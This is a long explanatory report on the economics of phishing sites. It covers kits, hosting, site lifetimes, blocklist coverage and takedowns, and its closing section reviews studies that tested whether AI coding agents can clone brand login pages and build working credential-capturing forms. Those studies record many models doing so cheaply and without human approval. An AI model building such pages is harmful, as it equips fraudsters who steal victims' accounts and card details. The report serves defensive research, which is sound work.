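# How AI coding agents change the cost of running phishing sites

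## What does it take to run a phishing site, and what had kits already made cheap?

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted organisation, such as a bank, postal service or email provider, to trick people into giving up passwords, card numbers or access to their accounts. Much of it uses fake websites. The attacker sends a message with a link to a page that looks like the real organisation's, and receives whatever the victim types there.

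Many phishers use a *phishing kit* instead of building the website themselves. A kit is a ready-made package of files that sets up a fake site and passes on what victims enter, and phishers have been able to download, rent or buy one for close to two decades. *Coding agents*, AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision, are another way to get a working site without knowing how to program. What agents add therefore depends on how much of a phisher's cost came from the website and how much of that cost kits had already removed.

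### One attack, from set-up to fraud

On the evening of 17 September 2020, a Dutch research team that had just begun to measure phishing in the Netherlands received a text message that seemed to come from DigiD, the login that residents use for government services. It reported a suspicious login and told the recipient to verify the account at once or lose it. *Catching Phishers By Their Bait* (Bijmans, Booij and colleagues, 2021) describes the site behind the link. Someone had registered the web address about six hours before the message arrived and had the site fully working three hours after registering it. Visitors landed on a page in DigiD's style that asked them to prove their identity through their bank. When they picked a bank from a list, the site took them to a copy of that bank's login page, which recorded what they typed. The site was gone within a day.

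The *fake page* is the part a victim sees, with a logo, layout and form that look like the real ones. The DigiD attacker took it from a kit, and the researchers recognised the kit's family.

A phishing page needs an address, usually a *domain name*. *Registrars* sell domain names, and a *registry* runs each ending, such as .com. Bijmans and colleagues describe the cost of registering a new name as small. For the 818 domains where they could date the steps, the site came online on average three hours after registration, and the kit was in place an hour later.

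*Hosting* is space on a server that visitors can reach over the internet. Phishers often rent a virtual private server, a slice of a larger machine, and ordinary commercial companies seem to meet their needs. Of the ten hosting companies that Bijmans and colleagues found most often, only one had a reputation for resisting police requests. They inferred that phishers do not expect a site to last and so do not pay extra to keep it online longer. Attackers who want more than ordinary hosting can look for it in criminal groups on the messaging app Telegram. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) examined 1.1 million messages from such groups and found that about 19% advertised computing, network or communication services. A single group posted over half of those adverts.

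The site also needs a *certificate*, a file issued by a *certificate authority* that lets the site use an encrypted connection. Google's Chrome browser has marked pages without encryption as "not secure" since 2018, so a fake bank page without a certificate looks wrong to anyone who glances at the address bar. Phishers can get certificates for free, and 67% of the Dutch phishing sites used free ones from one issuer, Let's Encrypt. Every new certificate is recorded in public *certificate transparency logs*, and Bijmans and colleagues found their phishing sites by watching those logs for suspicious names.

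Then someone has to bring in victims by email, text message or social media post, often as a separate operation from running the site. Han, Kheir and Balzarotti (2016) let attackers install phishing pages on a decoy server for *PhishEye*, and only one attacker tried to send the phishing emails from it. Instead of sending messages, some fraudsters advertise fake online shops on Google or Meta and take card details at the checkout. Ford Merrill of the security company SecAlliance told the journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2025) that such shops stay up longer than other phishing sites, because it takes far more time for anyone to flag them as fraud.

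The kit collects the stolen data and sends each entry to an address the phisher has chosen, which in 2008 was nearly always an email account.

*Cash-out* turns the data into money. Phishers can drain the accounts themselves or sell the logins to other criminals. Krebs on Security describes a newer method in its report on Lighthouse, a China-based operation that Google sued in November 2025. The phishing site tries to add the victim's card to a mobile wallet on a phone that the criminals hold. The bank sends the victim a one-time code to approve this, and the fake page asks for the code. If the victim enters it, the criminals have a working copy of the card. They usually load several victims' cards onto each phone and wait seven to ten days before they sell the phone or spend with it. The codes expire within minutes, so even with a kit, phishers have to pay someone to sit at the phones while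 the messages go out.

### Three kinds of address, and who can remove each

A phisher can buy a domain, break into somebody else's website, or use a free address from a hosting company. This choice determines who can carry out a *takedown*, the removal of a single phishing site.

| Address | Cost to the attacker | Who can remove the site | Who else suffers if the whole domain goes |
|---|---|---|---|
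| Maliciously registered domain (bought for use in an attack) | A small fee, little effort | The host, the registrar or the registry | Nobody |
| Compromised site (a legitimate website the attacker has broken into) | No fee, more effort | The site's owner or its host | The legitimate owner |
| Free subdomain (an address under a hosting company's own domain) | Little or nothing | The hosting company | Every other customer under that domain |

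Domains bought for phishing are the easiest for defenders to handle, because a registrar can suspend one without harming anyone else. Defenders also get the least warning of them. Of the 818 domains that Bijmans and colleagues could date, only 14% had been registered more than a day before the site came online.

Phishers once relied mainly on compromised sites. Han and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 71.4% of the domains that hosted phishing pages belonged to legitimate owners whose sites attackers had broken into. A registrar can switch off such a domain, but that also takes the owner's legitimate site offline, so in practice the job of removing the phishing page falls to the host or to the owner, who may not know anything is wrong. Bijmans and colleagues found only 18 compromised sites among 1,363, but this is weak evidence of how common they were in the Netherlands, because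 the team looked for newly issued certificates and a compromised site usually has a certificate already.

When a phishing site uses a free subdomain, only the hosting company can act against it with any precision. The early kit studies contain little about free subdomains. Bijmans and colleagues put 66 of their 1,363 sites (4.8%) in a class of long, deceptive subdomains. Both examples they print are under hosting companies' own domains, but the class also includes hijacked sites.

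A *blocklist* is a list of known bad addresses that browsers and filters use to warn visitors or stop them. It works the same way on every kind of address, and it keeps victims away without taking the page down. Whichever method defenders use, the attacker then faces a *replacement cost*, meaning what it takes to put up a new site after losing one. The attacker still has the kit, the list of targets and the means of sending messages, but needs a new address, a place to host the page, and an hour or two.

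### A few authors, many users

Before kits, copying the target site was the slow part of phishing. *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers* (Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues, 2022) calls it the most time-consuming and error-prone operation in an attack, and phishers must repeat it often because a campaign may last only hours. A kit lets one person do that work for many others. The paper describes a small community of expert kit authors and a much larger one of phishers, many with little technical skill, who unpack the kit on a server, fill in where the stolen data should go and start sending messages. Kits were already easy to use in 2008. For *There is No Free Phish* (2008), Cova, Kruegel and Vigna gathered 584 kits in two months and found that a phisher could redirect the stolen data by changing one line.

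A decade later, *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas, Li et al., 2017), a study by Google and the University of California, Berkeley, showed how widely kits were shared. It counted 12.4 million potential victims of phishing kits in the year to March 2017 and found 4,069 distinct kits behind them. The most popular kit imitated the Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail login pages, and 2,599 people used it to steal 1.4 million logins, or roughly 540 each. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, also found small numbers of kits in use across many sites. Dark Reading reported that Akamai counted 14 variants of PayPal kits on 1,669 domains and 62 variants of Microsoft kits on 3,897.

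On Telegram, Bijmans and colleagues saw kit authors give away limited trial versions, rent kits by the week (one advert asked €75 for a page with templates for several Dutch banks) and sell them outright at a fixed price. Sold kits often ended up free because people leaked them to spite the seller. But of the 150 working kits that Cova and colleagues took from live phishing sites, 61 secretly sent a copy of the stolen data to somebody other than the phisher, probably the kit's author.

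The Dutch study shows how concentrated the supply of kits could be. Bijmans and colleagues collected 70 kits aimed at Dutch bank customers, 46 from Telegram channels and 24 from phishing servers whose operators had left the files in the open. They sorted 53 of the kits into ten families by shared files, then looked for the kits on live sites for four months. Almost 89% of the 1,363 sites they identified came from one family, built on a framework known as uAdmin. Ukrainian prosecutors reported the arrest of its developer in February 2021. The team recognised sites by file names or sentences from kits it already knew, so its count would have missed any page written from scratch.

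Some kit authors went on to run the rest of the business. A *phishing service*, also called phishing-as-a-service, rents kits, hosting and support to other criminals. Lighthouse is the best-documented example, mostly because of Google's lawsuit. Krebs on Security lists the groups described in the complaint: developers who supply the software and templates, data brokers with lists of targets, spammers with tools for bulk texting, a theft group that turns the stolen data into money, and administrators who run support channels and recruit. Customers could buy weekly, monthly, seasonal, annual or permanent licences, according to the part of the complaint quoted in Schneier on Security's *Scam USPS and E-Z Pass Texts and Websites* (2025). These are allegations by a plaintiff with a stake in the case, since Google's logos appeared on at least a quarter of the templates. But they fit what independent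 researchers had found earlier about the division of labour.

Kits can now imitate far more organisations than they once could. Only two kits in Cova and colleagues' 2008 collection could imitate more than one. According to Google's complaint, Lighthouse has over 600 templates covering more than 400 organisations. For *The Phishing Kits Economy in Cybercrime Markets*, the security company Flare, which sells monitoring of criminal markets, searched a year of messages and forum posts about kits. About 44% of the 8,627 entries mentioned kits that imitate several brands at once.

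### Inside 1,300 kits

*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed recent study of phishing kits. It covers 1,300 kits seen between 2020 and March 2023, before coding agents were a practical option for criminals, so it is a useful baseline here. Of these kits, 589 came from a public collection and 732 from a security company's daily feed, with 21 appearing in both.

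To measure copying, Ousat and colleagues mapped how the server code in each kit branches and calls its own functions, converted each map into numbers, and grouped kits with similar numbers. They found that 276 kits (21%) were structurally identical to other kits. The largest group held 17 kits, which surfaced between November 2022 and late February 2023 and targeted banks such as Wells Fargo and Bank of America. These kits differed slightly in the wording shown to victims, the pages included, and where they sent the stolen data.

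University of Ottawa researchers, in *Phishing Kits Source Code Similarity Distribution*, compared the text of 20,871 kits and found that 90% of them shared at least 90% of their code with another kit. This is compatible with the much lower figure of 21%, which covers only kits whose underlying program has exactly the same structure. The Ottawa team also counted near-copies and included the code of the visible page.

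The kits were often of low quality. In the 1,300 kits, Ousat and colleagues found 284 (21.8%) that made no attempt to hide the page from security scanners, the automated programs that look for phishing. Another 126 all used the same set of files to hide the page, so a defender who had seen it once could recognise it again. Venturi and colleagues searched 2,245 kits for a shorter list of hiding methods and found at least one in only 41%. These figures don't represent all phishing, because researchers get their kits from sites that have been caught, and sites that do not hide are the easiest to catch. Ousat and colleagues say the kits they missed may be more sophisticated.

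Crude kits still collected a lot of data. In the security company's feed, 43% of the kits sent stolen data to the phisher through Telegram bots, which anyone can create for free. Ousat and colleagues queried 292 of these bots every three hours for 101 days and received 8,635 messages. The messages included 370 sets of card details, 425 one-time codes sent by text message, and 509 username and password pairs for well-known financial institutions and large companies. The team reported the card details to the issuers' fraud departments, which cancelled the cards that were still active.

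Kit collections don't show how many submissions an installed kit received, but the decoy server that Han and colleagues ran from September 2015 to January 2016 does. Attackers uploaded 643 different kits and properly installed 474 of them, typically within minutes. Of those 474, 375 imitated PayPal. Only 127 kits drew any visitor who looked like a real victim. They drew 2,468 such visitors in all, of whom 215 submitted something, which is fewer than one submission for every two installed kits. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the team filtered out anyone who might have been a security researcher, but it is unlikely to be large.

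People often cite the same experiment as showing that kits stay active for less than ten days. That figure is an average for only the kits that drew victims, whose first visitors came about two days after installation and last about ten days after. Later work points to much shorter lives, and it includes *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which analysed a year of victim traffic.

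Returns that low make sense only if a site costs almost nothing. Han and colleagues describe attackers who spread many pages across hijacked servers and move on as the pages are blocklisted. Attackers could not work this way if they had to write each page by hand, and by 2016 they no longer had to, at least for pages imitating PayPal.

### Common brands and unusual targets

Kit authors had covered some targets much more than others. Ousat and colleagues sorted their 1,300 kits by target and found 186 for banks, 151 for cloud services, 112 for credit unions, 88 for social networks, and 77 for postal and delivery companies. Government had 28, telecom companies 23, and medical services 3. A phisher imitating a large American bank had many kits to choose from, including 22 for Bank of America alone, but one imitating a regional hospital's staff portal would most likely have found no kit and needed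 someone who could write the page.

This is an inference from the kits on offer, and finding three medical kits in 1,300 could mean either that such pages were hard to make or that few criminals wanted them. Norton Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security software, examined kits that imitated several organisations (one covered both the Australian and the Norwegian post). It found that a kit author could add a target with minimal effort by changing a few files that control the page's appearance and reusing the rest. So the obstacle for an ordinary phisher was probably a lack of skill rather than the hours required, which meant having to find, persuade and pay someone who could do the work, for a page with perhaps one use. Someone renting from a phishing service had the same problem if the target was not on the template list.

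Attackers do not always need a page that imitates an unusual organisation to target it, because its employees may well use the same email or cloud provider as everyone else. The largest category in the collection, with 255 kits, consists of generic and spear-phishing pages (spear phishing targets chosen individuals). With a common kit and a well-aimed message, attackers could already reach many people at organisations that kit authors had never heard of. Attackers needed a programmer when the victim had to recognise the page as their own employer's, supplier's or local council's.

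How often phishers paid for such work before coding agents is unknown. Kit studies start from kits, so they cannot count the sites built without one. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 10% of the phishing sites active in 2013 left evidence of a kit. They treat that as a lower bound, since the detection method had gaps and phishers may delete the files after installing them. The other 90% must be a mixture of sites built from undetected kits and sites with custom-written pages. If many had custom-written pages, there was more programming work for agents to take over than the kit studies alone suggest.

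## How long do phishing sites stay up, and how fast are they caught?

How much coding agents save an attacker depends partly on how long phishing sites last, because sites that go down sooner have to be replaced more often. Published lifetimes range from a few hours to more than two weeks, mostly because researchers have measured different things. Some measured the period over which victims visited, while others measured how long the page or its domain name lasted.

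### When the victims arrive

The fullest record of victims comes from *Sunrise to Sunset*, a study by Oest and colleagues with a large financial company, evidently PayPal, where three of them were employed. Many phishing pages load images or other files from the real company's servers, and some send victims on to the real site after taking their details, so the company's logs record the visits. The team searched the logs from October 2018 to September 2019 for traffic from known phishing addresses. They found 404,628 such addresses and 4.8 million visits by people the company could recognise as its customers.

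The researchers built a timeline from visits by customers whose accounts criminals later entered or defrauded, since the phishing page had almost certainly fooled them. On average, the first of these victims arrived 8 hours 44 minutes before the page's address appeared in a feed of known phishing addresses. The last arrived 12 hours 26 minutes after it appeared, about 21 hours after the first. By the time an address reached a feed, 62.73% of the victims had already visited the page. One feed belonged to the company and the other to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools reports from banks, internet providers and security companies.

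The *detection delay*, the time between a site's start and its first appearance in a defender's records, was a little longer still. Visits that look like attackers testing their own pages came 9 hours 42 minutes before detection on average, so the first victim typically arrived within an hour of the tests. Public reports came too late to shorten the delay much, since the first report of a phishing email came an average of 9.6 hours after the emails began to arrive.

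Once an address was in the feeds, browser warnings took effect fairly quickly. Oest and colleagues compared how often pages fooled people whose browsers show such warnings, before and after detection. Within an hour of detection, the rate fell to about 72% of its earlier level. It was 44% after two hours and stayed below 10% from the seventh hour. Most of the harm therefore happened before any defender knew about the site.

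These results cover one brand, and only the phishing pages that connected to its servers, which accounted for about 39% of the known phishing hostnames targeting it. The analysis is also limited to the week before and the week after each report, which keeps a few very long attacks from raising the averages.

The 21-hour average is also a poor guide to how long the largest attacks lasted. Grouping addresses by domain raised the average time between the first and last victim to 13.55 days. The largest 10% of these groups accounted for 89.13% of the customers who visited a phishing page. The biggest attack ran for 259 days on a hacked website and drew 145,306 visits from known customers, while another drew 49,627 in a single day. Half of the 20 largest attacks lasted ten days or less, so an attack could reach many people without lasting long.

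The difference between 21 hours and 13.55 days comes largely from attackers changing addresses. Oest and colleagues reported some of the biggest attacks by hand, and found that by the time an address reached the blocklists, the attackers had moved to another address on the same server. They lost one address but kept the domain, hosting and kit. The kits behind these attacks were sophisticated but available off the shelf. So in 2019 the most successful phishers could already replace a blocked address for almost nothing, and a coding agent would have saved them little on this step.

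### Half the pages go within hours, and a few last for weeks

For *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) collected 286,237 phishing addresses from APWG's feed over five months. A program visited each one every 30 minutes until three visits in a row failed. The pages stayed up for a mean of 54 hours and a median of 5.46 hours. One page imitating Microsoft lasted more than 38 days.

The *mean* is the ordinary average, and the *median* is the middle value when the values are in order. If five sites last 1, 2, 5, 10 and 252 hours, their median lifetime is 5 hours and their mean is 54, even though four of the five were gone within ten hours. The median is better for judging whether a typical site will still be up this evening, while the mean is better for estimating how many sites an attacker needs. Keeping one page online continuously for 30 days would take about 13 sites at the mean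 of 54 hours each, but using the median would give an estimate of 144.

Phishing lifetimes were already this lopsided in 2007. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, took reports from PhishTank, a public collection that volunteers check, and tested each site twice an hour for eight weeks. The 1,695 ordinary sites stayed up for a mean of 61.69 hours and a median of 19.52. Of these, 57% were gone within 24 hours of being reported, but one stayed up for over seventeen weeks.

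The lifetimes fitted a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In Moore and Clayton's fit, the logarithms had a mean of 3.01 and a standard deviation of 1.47. This implies a median of e^3.01, or about 20 hours, and a mean of e^(3.01 + 1.47²/2), or about 60 hours, both close to what they observed. They explained the shape by the number of things that have to go right before a site comes down. Somebody has to notice it, for example, and it helps if the host is used to removing phishing sites and the bank has contacts with the police in the host's country. If several of these go wrong at once, a site can stay up for weeks.

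The median phishing site lifetime fell from 19.52 hours in Moore and Clayton's 2007 study to 5.46 hours in Lee and colleagues' study, while the mean barely changed. Both teams started the clock when a site was reported and checked it every half hour, but part of the fall comes from other differences in method. Moore and Clayton left out sites that were already dead when they first looked, and kept retrying a site that stopped responding for at least 48 hours, whereas Lee and colleagues stopped after 90 minutes. Both choices make the 2007 lifetimes look longer. If the rest of the fall is real, defenders or attackers now end the typical site much sooner, while the longest-lasting sites survive about as long as before.

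A bigger problem with reading 5.46 hours as the life of a phishing site is that the count begins only when APWG lists the address. Lee and colleagues treat the time before that as negligible, citing *Sunrise to Sunset*, but in that study it lasted nearly nine hours and included most of the victims. Their figure is better understood as how long a typical page stays up after defenders learn about it.

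Lee and colleagues also conclude that changing a phishing page's appearance helps it survive, but their data may not show this. Pages that changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, against less than two hours for pages that changed once. However, their program checked pages only every half hour, so a page had to be online for at least 50 hours before it could show 100 changes. Long-lived pages would therefore have the most recorded changes even if changing did nothing to keep them online.

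### How long the domain name lasts

A domain name can exist long before and after the phishing page that uses it. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 domains that appeared in phishing reports between July 2021 and October 2024. They classed 66.1% as maliciously registered and the rest as compromised. The maliciously registered domains were detected a median of 16.3 days and a mean of 206.4 days after registration. After detection, phishing domains took an average of 11.5 days to leave the *zone file*, the registry's list of active domain names under an ending such as .com.

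Sixteen days is hard to reconcile with the Dutch phishing sites described earlier, where attackers had registered only 14% of the datable domains more than a day before the site came online. Perhaps attackers elsewhere keep domains in reserve, or run sites for weeks before anyone reports them. The figure may also include some hacked sites. Lim and colleagues sorted domains by rules, one of which selects names that contain no English word, and a hacked shop with a Polish or Turkish name could match it. When they checked 1,000 of their maliciously registered domains by hand, they found no sign of an earlier legitimate site, but 72.3% had no archived history to check.

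The median detection time for compromised domains was 86 days, but this is a poor measure of how quickly phishing is caught because it counts from when the legitimate owner registered the domain, perhaps years before anyone broke in. Domains imitating Microsoft took a median of 440 days to detect, compared with 1.4 days for those imitating the US Postal Service (USPS). Much of this difference probably has the same cause, since nearly half of the Microsoft domains were compromised, while attackers had bought 90% of the USPS domains for phishing.

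The figure of 11.5 days after detection has a similar weakness. Lim and colleagues describe the domains as remaining accessible throughout, but a zone file records domain names and does not show whether a phishing page is still there. Most pages in Lee and colleagues' study were gone within six hours of being listed. So the domain name usually lasts days longer than the page, and its owner could put up another page in that time.

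### Comparing the clocks

The table shows what each team timed and on which sites.

| Study | Sites in the sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oest and colleagues | Pages imitating one financial brand and visible in its logs, 2018–19 | First victim's visit | Address enters a defender's feed | Mean 8 hours 44 minutes |
| Oest and colleagues | The same pages | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | Mean about 21 hours |
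| Oest and colleagues | The same pages, grouped by domain | First victim's visit | Last victim's visit | Mean 13.55 days |
| Moore and Clayton | Ordinary sites still alive after a PhishTank report, 2007 | PhishTank receives the report | Page disappears or changes | Mean 61.69 hours, median 19.52 |
| Lee and colleagues | Addresses from APWG's feed, all brands | APWG lists the address | Page fails three checks in a row | Mean 54.04 hours, median 5.46 |
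| Lim and colleagues | Domains classed as maliciously registered, 2021–24 | Domain registration | A blocklist detects the domain | Mean 206.4 days, median 16.3 |
| Lim and colleagues | All phishing domains, 2021–24 | A blocklist detects the domain | Domain leaves the zone file | Mean 11.5 days |

Fake USPS pages give the clearest idea of how the stages fit together, because attackers mostly bought domains for them. The median domain reached a blocklist 1.4 days after registration, and the median page was gone 1.76 hours after APWG listed it. Together, these figures put the whole life of such a site at about a day or two, but this is only a rough estimate because the medians come from separate samples.

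### How much do blocklists catch?

Google Safe Browsing is the blocklist behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Lee and colleagues found that it listed only 18.4% of their 286,237 addresses, and took an average of 4.5 days to list each one. The best of the seven other blocklists they checked, OpenPhish, listed just under 6%.

Google took 4.5 days on average to list an address, but a few very slow listings raised that average, and the median was 5.8 hours. The addresses it listed stayed up for a median of 7.86 hours, so the typical one was probably still live when the warning appeared, though not for long. Lee and colleagues also report that 83.93% of sites had disappeared before Google detected them. They sometimes describe this as the share of listings that came too late, and sometimes as the share of sites that died before the average listing time. If it is the second, the figure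 exaggerates the problem, because the average is much longer than the typical listing time.

*PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), the best-known test of blocklists, found nearly the opposite. The team put up thousands of harmless copies of PayPal's login page, with the company's permission, reported them to the blocklists, and checked each address at least every ten minutes for a week. Google listed 92.9% of the plain pages, in a little under an hour on average. Microsoft's SmartScreen, which protects the Edge browser, listed 93.2% but took nearly three hours.

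A blocklist operator has to learn that an address exists and then confirm that it is phishing. *PhishTime* mainly tested how quickly and reliably operators confirm a site, because it reported every plain page immediately and kept it online for a week. In real attacks, nobody sends Google the address at launch, and half the pages are gone a few hours after APWG learns of them. The *PhishTime* figure therefore shows what blocklists can do when they have the address, and 18.4% is much closer to what a phisher faces in practice.

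The pages in *PhishTime* were also easy to detect. When the researchers added concealment measures common on real phishing sites, the average time to a listing rose to as much as 2 hours 58 minutes, and Google was up to 19% less likely to list the page at all. Google's list gave weaker protection on phones. Chrome and Safari on mobile devices blocked only 57.8% of the pages without concealment, although phones accounted for more than six in ten of the victims' visits in *Sunrise to Sunset*. These measurements date from 2019, and browsers may have closed the gap since.

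It is less clear why Google missed so many addresses that APWG already had. Lee and colleagues suggest that Google is not a member of APWG and cannot see its data. Yet *PhishTime* found that Google listed 98.1% of test pages within the week when they were reported only to APWG, compared with just 16.2% of those reported only to PayPal. Either Google stopped receiving APWG's data between 2019 and the later study, or it still receives the addresses but finds many of the pages gone when it checks them.

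These channels can also fail without anyone noticing. Google's coverage of the plain test pages fell from 100% in July 2019 to 64.8% in September. *PhishTime* tentatively traces the drop to a fault in PayPal's system for spotting phishing pages, which PayPal fixed after the researchers reported it. In *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*, APWG has since set out plans to measure blocklist delays continuously, which would catch such a fault sooner.

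Blocklists have long been weakest when a site is new. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* tested eight anti-phishing browser toolbars on 191 phishing addresses less than 30 minutes old. Most of the blocklists caught fewer than 20% at the start, and between 47% and 83% twelve hours later. By then most of the campaigns had ended, since 63% lasted less than two hours.

The most recent figures, from October 2026, show that coverage depends heavily on the type of scam. *ReDence* (2026) tested four protection tools on 4,042 scam websites of 17 kinds. At the first check, Google Safe Browsing flagged 16.3% and SmartScreen 15.2%. At least one of the four tools flagged 61.2% of the 934 sites that tried to steal login details, against 17.4% of the others. Someone protected by a single browser would have less coverage than 61.2%, but the result suggests that 18.4% may be too low for ordinary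 login phishing today, or that some of the four tools detect addresses that Google does not.

Other new work does not establish how long phishing sites now last. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a collection of 67,502 scans of phishing and legitimate websites, says that observing takedowns would require repeated captures of the same domains. The lifetime figures above all use data from before mid-2025, so they cannot show whether phishing sites have become shorter-lived since criminals began using AI tools.

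### How fast is a takedown?

Taking a site down also protects people whose browsers show no warning. Using visitor statistics from 20 phishing sites, Moore and Clayton estimated that a site would collect about 18 people's details if it came down within a day of the first report, and about 8 more for each further day. The estimate is partly guesswork, because they halved the raw counts after finding that 214 of 414 entries on other phishing sites were obviously fake. Results also varied widely between sites. One site drew over 500 responses in a day, but they left it out of the average because some of its data was missing.

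In a follow-up a year later, reported by CircleID (2008), Moore and Clayton found that phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the bank's takedown company did not know of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them only after somebody else had. The takedown companies were not sharing what they knew about phishing sites with each other.

Netcraft, which sells takedowns, reports a median phishing takedown time of 33 minutes in *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* The figure comes from the company's own cases, and it may well be accurate for sites that Netcraft has found at hosts with which it has standing arrangements. But it cannot cover sites that Netcraft never found, and a company's takedown times do not normally include the hours before it found a site. Findings by Oest and colleagues suggest that most victims visit during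 those hours. If detection takes nine hours, cutting a takedown from five hours to 33 minutes shortens the site's life by about a third.

Attackers had also begun to automate parts of their work by 2007. Moore and Clayton tracked a gang known as rock-phish, whose domains led to a pool of hijacked computers that passed visitors on to the gang's own servers. They counted the machines and domains the gang gained and lost each day. New machines tended to appear on the days when old ones vanished (a correlation of 0.74), while purchases of new domains followed removals only loosely (0.34). They suggested that the gang used software to replace lost machines but still chose its domains by hand. The rock-phish domains had a median life of 55 hours, nearly three times that of an ordinary phishing site.

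### Who ends a phishing site?

When a site goes offline, the error message gives a clue to what happened. Browsers use the domain name system (DNS) to turn a website's name into the numeric address of a server, and a DNS error means that the name no longer leads anywhere. Lee and colleagues studied 90,356 domains imitating the ten brands that phishers copied most, and 67% ended with a DNS error. Another 27% ended with a "page not found" error, meaning that the server still responded but the page was gone. Across all the addresses in the study, 64% ended with a DNS error.

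DNS errors ended 66.6% of the phishing sites on web hosting services such as Wix, and 67.8% of the sites elsewhere. Registrars and registries can switch off a domain, but a registrar has no part in removing one customer's subdomain from a hosting service. Either the hosting company or the attacker removed the sites on hosting services, so the figures do not support crediting the DNS errors to registrars and registries.

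An older study, *Dead Phish*, has the same problem. It found that sites became unreachable soon after their DNS records disappeared, and concluded that defenders must be removing the sites as well as the domain names. But attackers who took down their own sites after finishing with them would produce the same pattern.

No study shows how often attackers abandon a site themselves. Lee and colleagues mention removal by phishers as one reason for missing pages, but their data cannot separate it from removal by defenders. Some apparent removals may not be real. About 3.2% of their addresses came back online after failing three checks in a row. Oest and colleagues also saw phishing sites that showed suspected investigators a fake notice saying the domain had been suspended, which a monitoring program could mistake for a takedown.

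How long phishing sites stay up varies with the brand they imitate. Pages imitating the parcel companies USPS, DHL and Evri had median lifespans of under two hours after APWG listed them, against 8.68 hours for Facebook and 12.62 for Instagram. Lee and colleagues attribute the short lifespans to a fast and aggressive style of attack, which would mean that parcel scammers plan to use each site only briefly. But the sites may have gone down quickly because they were easy to remove. Only about 6% of the domains imitating USPS were on web hosting services, compared with 69% for Facebook and 85% for Instagram. Parcel scammers mostly used their own domains, which registrars could suspend.

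An existing method could distinguish some takedowns from abandoned sites. *INFERMAL* (2025) measured the time from a malicious domain's first blocklist entry until the name stopped working, and checked whether the registrar or registry had put the domain on hold. A hold shows that a company acted. A domain that stops working without a hold is more likely to have been abandoned, although a hosting or DNS provider may have removed it. The check does not work for free subdomains, which have no registration of their own to put on hold.

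How much defenders gain from faster takedowns depends heavily on whether attackers lose their sites or abandon them. Suppose most phishers plan to use a site for only a day, which would fit the Dutch finding that they do not pay extra for hosting that resists removal. Then a takedown in the eleventh hour loses them a few late victims, and they would have paid for the next site anyway. If they would otherwise have kept the site running for weeks, each takedown forces them to build a replacement they had not planned for. Cheaper rebuilding would weaken takedowns much more in the second case, but we can't tell from the lifetime studies how common that case is.

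## How well can coding agents build a phishing site?

To replace lost sites cheaply, an attacker could give a coding agent up to three jobs. The first is copying the target's page, including the form that collects what victims type. The second is deployment, which means putting the copy on a server at an address people can reach. The third, for an attacker with many sites, is noticing when some go down and putting up others. Researchers have tested copying several times but have hardly tested deployment, and nobody seems to have published a test of an agent keeping many phishing sites running.

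### Copying a page

Early research on AI and phishing was mostly about messages. In 2023, Hazell used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised emails for about 600 members of the British Parliament. Roy, Thota and colleagues showed in *From Chatbots to Phishbots?* (2024) that commercial chatbots could also write web pages imitating well-known brands. Ji, Kim and colleagues point out in *PhishGen* (2026) that the 2024 study checked only that the requested parts, such as a login form, appeared in the output, so it didn't establish whether the pages worked.

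Malloy and Bissyandé (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, tested agents instead of chatbots. They asked about 40 AI models to copy the same website five times each, producing 200 sets of code. The models worked in a programming tool that let them create files and run commands without a person's approval. An attempt succeeded if the code ran without errors and showed a page on the researchers' own computer.

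Of the 37 models in the results, nine produced a working page every time, twelve succeeded on some attempts, and sixteen never succeeded. Overall, 82 of the 185 listed attempts (44%) worked. Many of the failures needed only small changes to run, but the researchers left them broken to imitate a user who cannot program. Meta's Llama models mostly described how to write the code without carrying out the steps. So a model that scored zero often worked badly with this particular tool, and may have been able to write the page.

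Malloy and Bissyandé also measured how closely each copy resembled the original by comparing images of the two pixel by pixel. Because they rescaled the results so that the best copy scored 100% and the worst 0%, a copy that scored 100% may still have been visibly wrong. Of the 21 models that produced at least one working page, four scored above 50% and the rest scored 31% or less. Pixel comparison is a crude measure, since a page with everything shifted slightly downwards would score badly but could still fool a visitor.

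No model took more than about 15 minutes, and the highest listed cost was $1.70. Fourteen models are listed at $0 because the researchers used them through GitHub Copilot, a subscription coding assistant, on an educational licence that did not log the cost of each request. Seven of the nine models that always succeeded are in this group, so the paper gives prices for only the other two, $0.45 and $1.70.

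GPT-4o's code ran on two of five attempts and scored 27% for similarity, while code from GPT-5.2-Codex, the newest OpenAI model tested, ran every time and scored 92%. The models in this test are already old. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and current models are probably at least as good at the programming.

The test leaves out most of what makes a phishing site useful to an attacker. None of the pages had a public web address, so the researchers could not learn how long one would stay online or how an attacker would bring in visitors. They also did not test whether the pages would deceive anyone or whether the forms saved what a visitor typed.

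### Do the copies work, and do they look right?

Ji and colleagues used 14 models to imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the American bank Wells Fargo, which produced 28,121 usable pages. A program entered made-up login details on each page, submitted them and checked whether the site had saved them. The site had saved them for 10,889 pages, or 38.7%. The most common fault, in 7,061 cases, was a form that appeared to accept the details but saved nothing.

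The team compared these pages with 64 real phishing kits for the same four brands, of which 37 (57.8%) worked. Three of the 14 models did better, with 70.9%, 79.1% and 89.7% of their pages working. This comparison is a little unfair to the kits because 13 of them could not be checked. They lacked the address where the stolen data should go, which a phisher would fill in before using the kit. Without those 13, 73% of the kits worked, and only two models did better.

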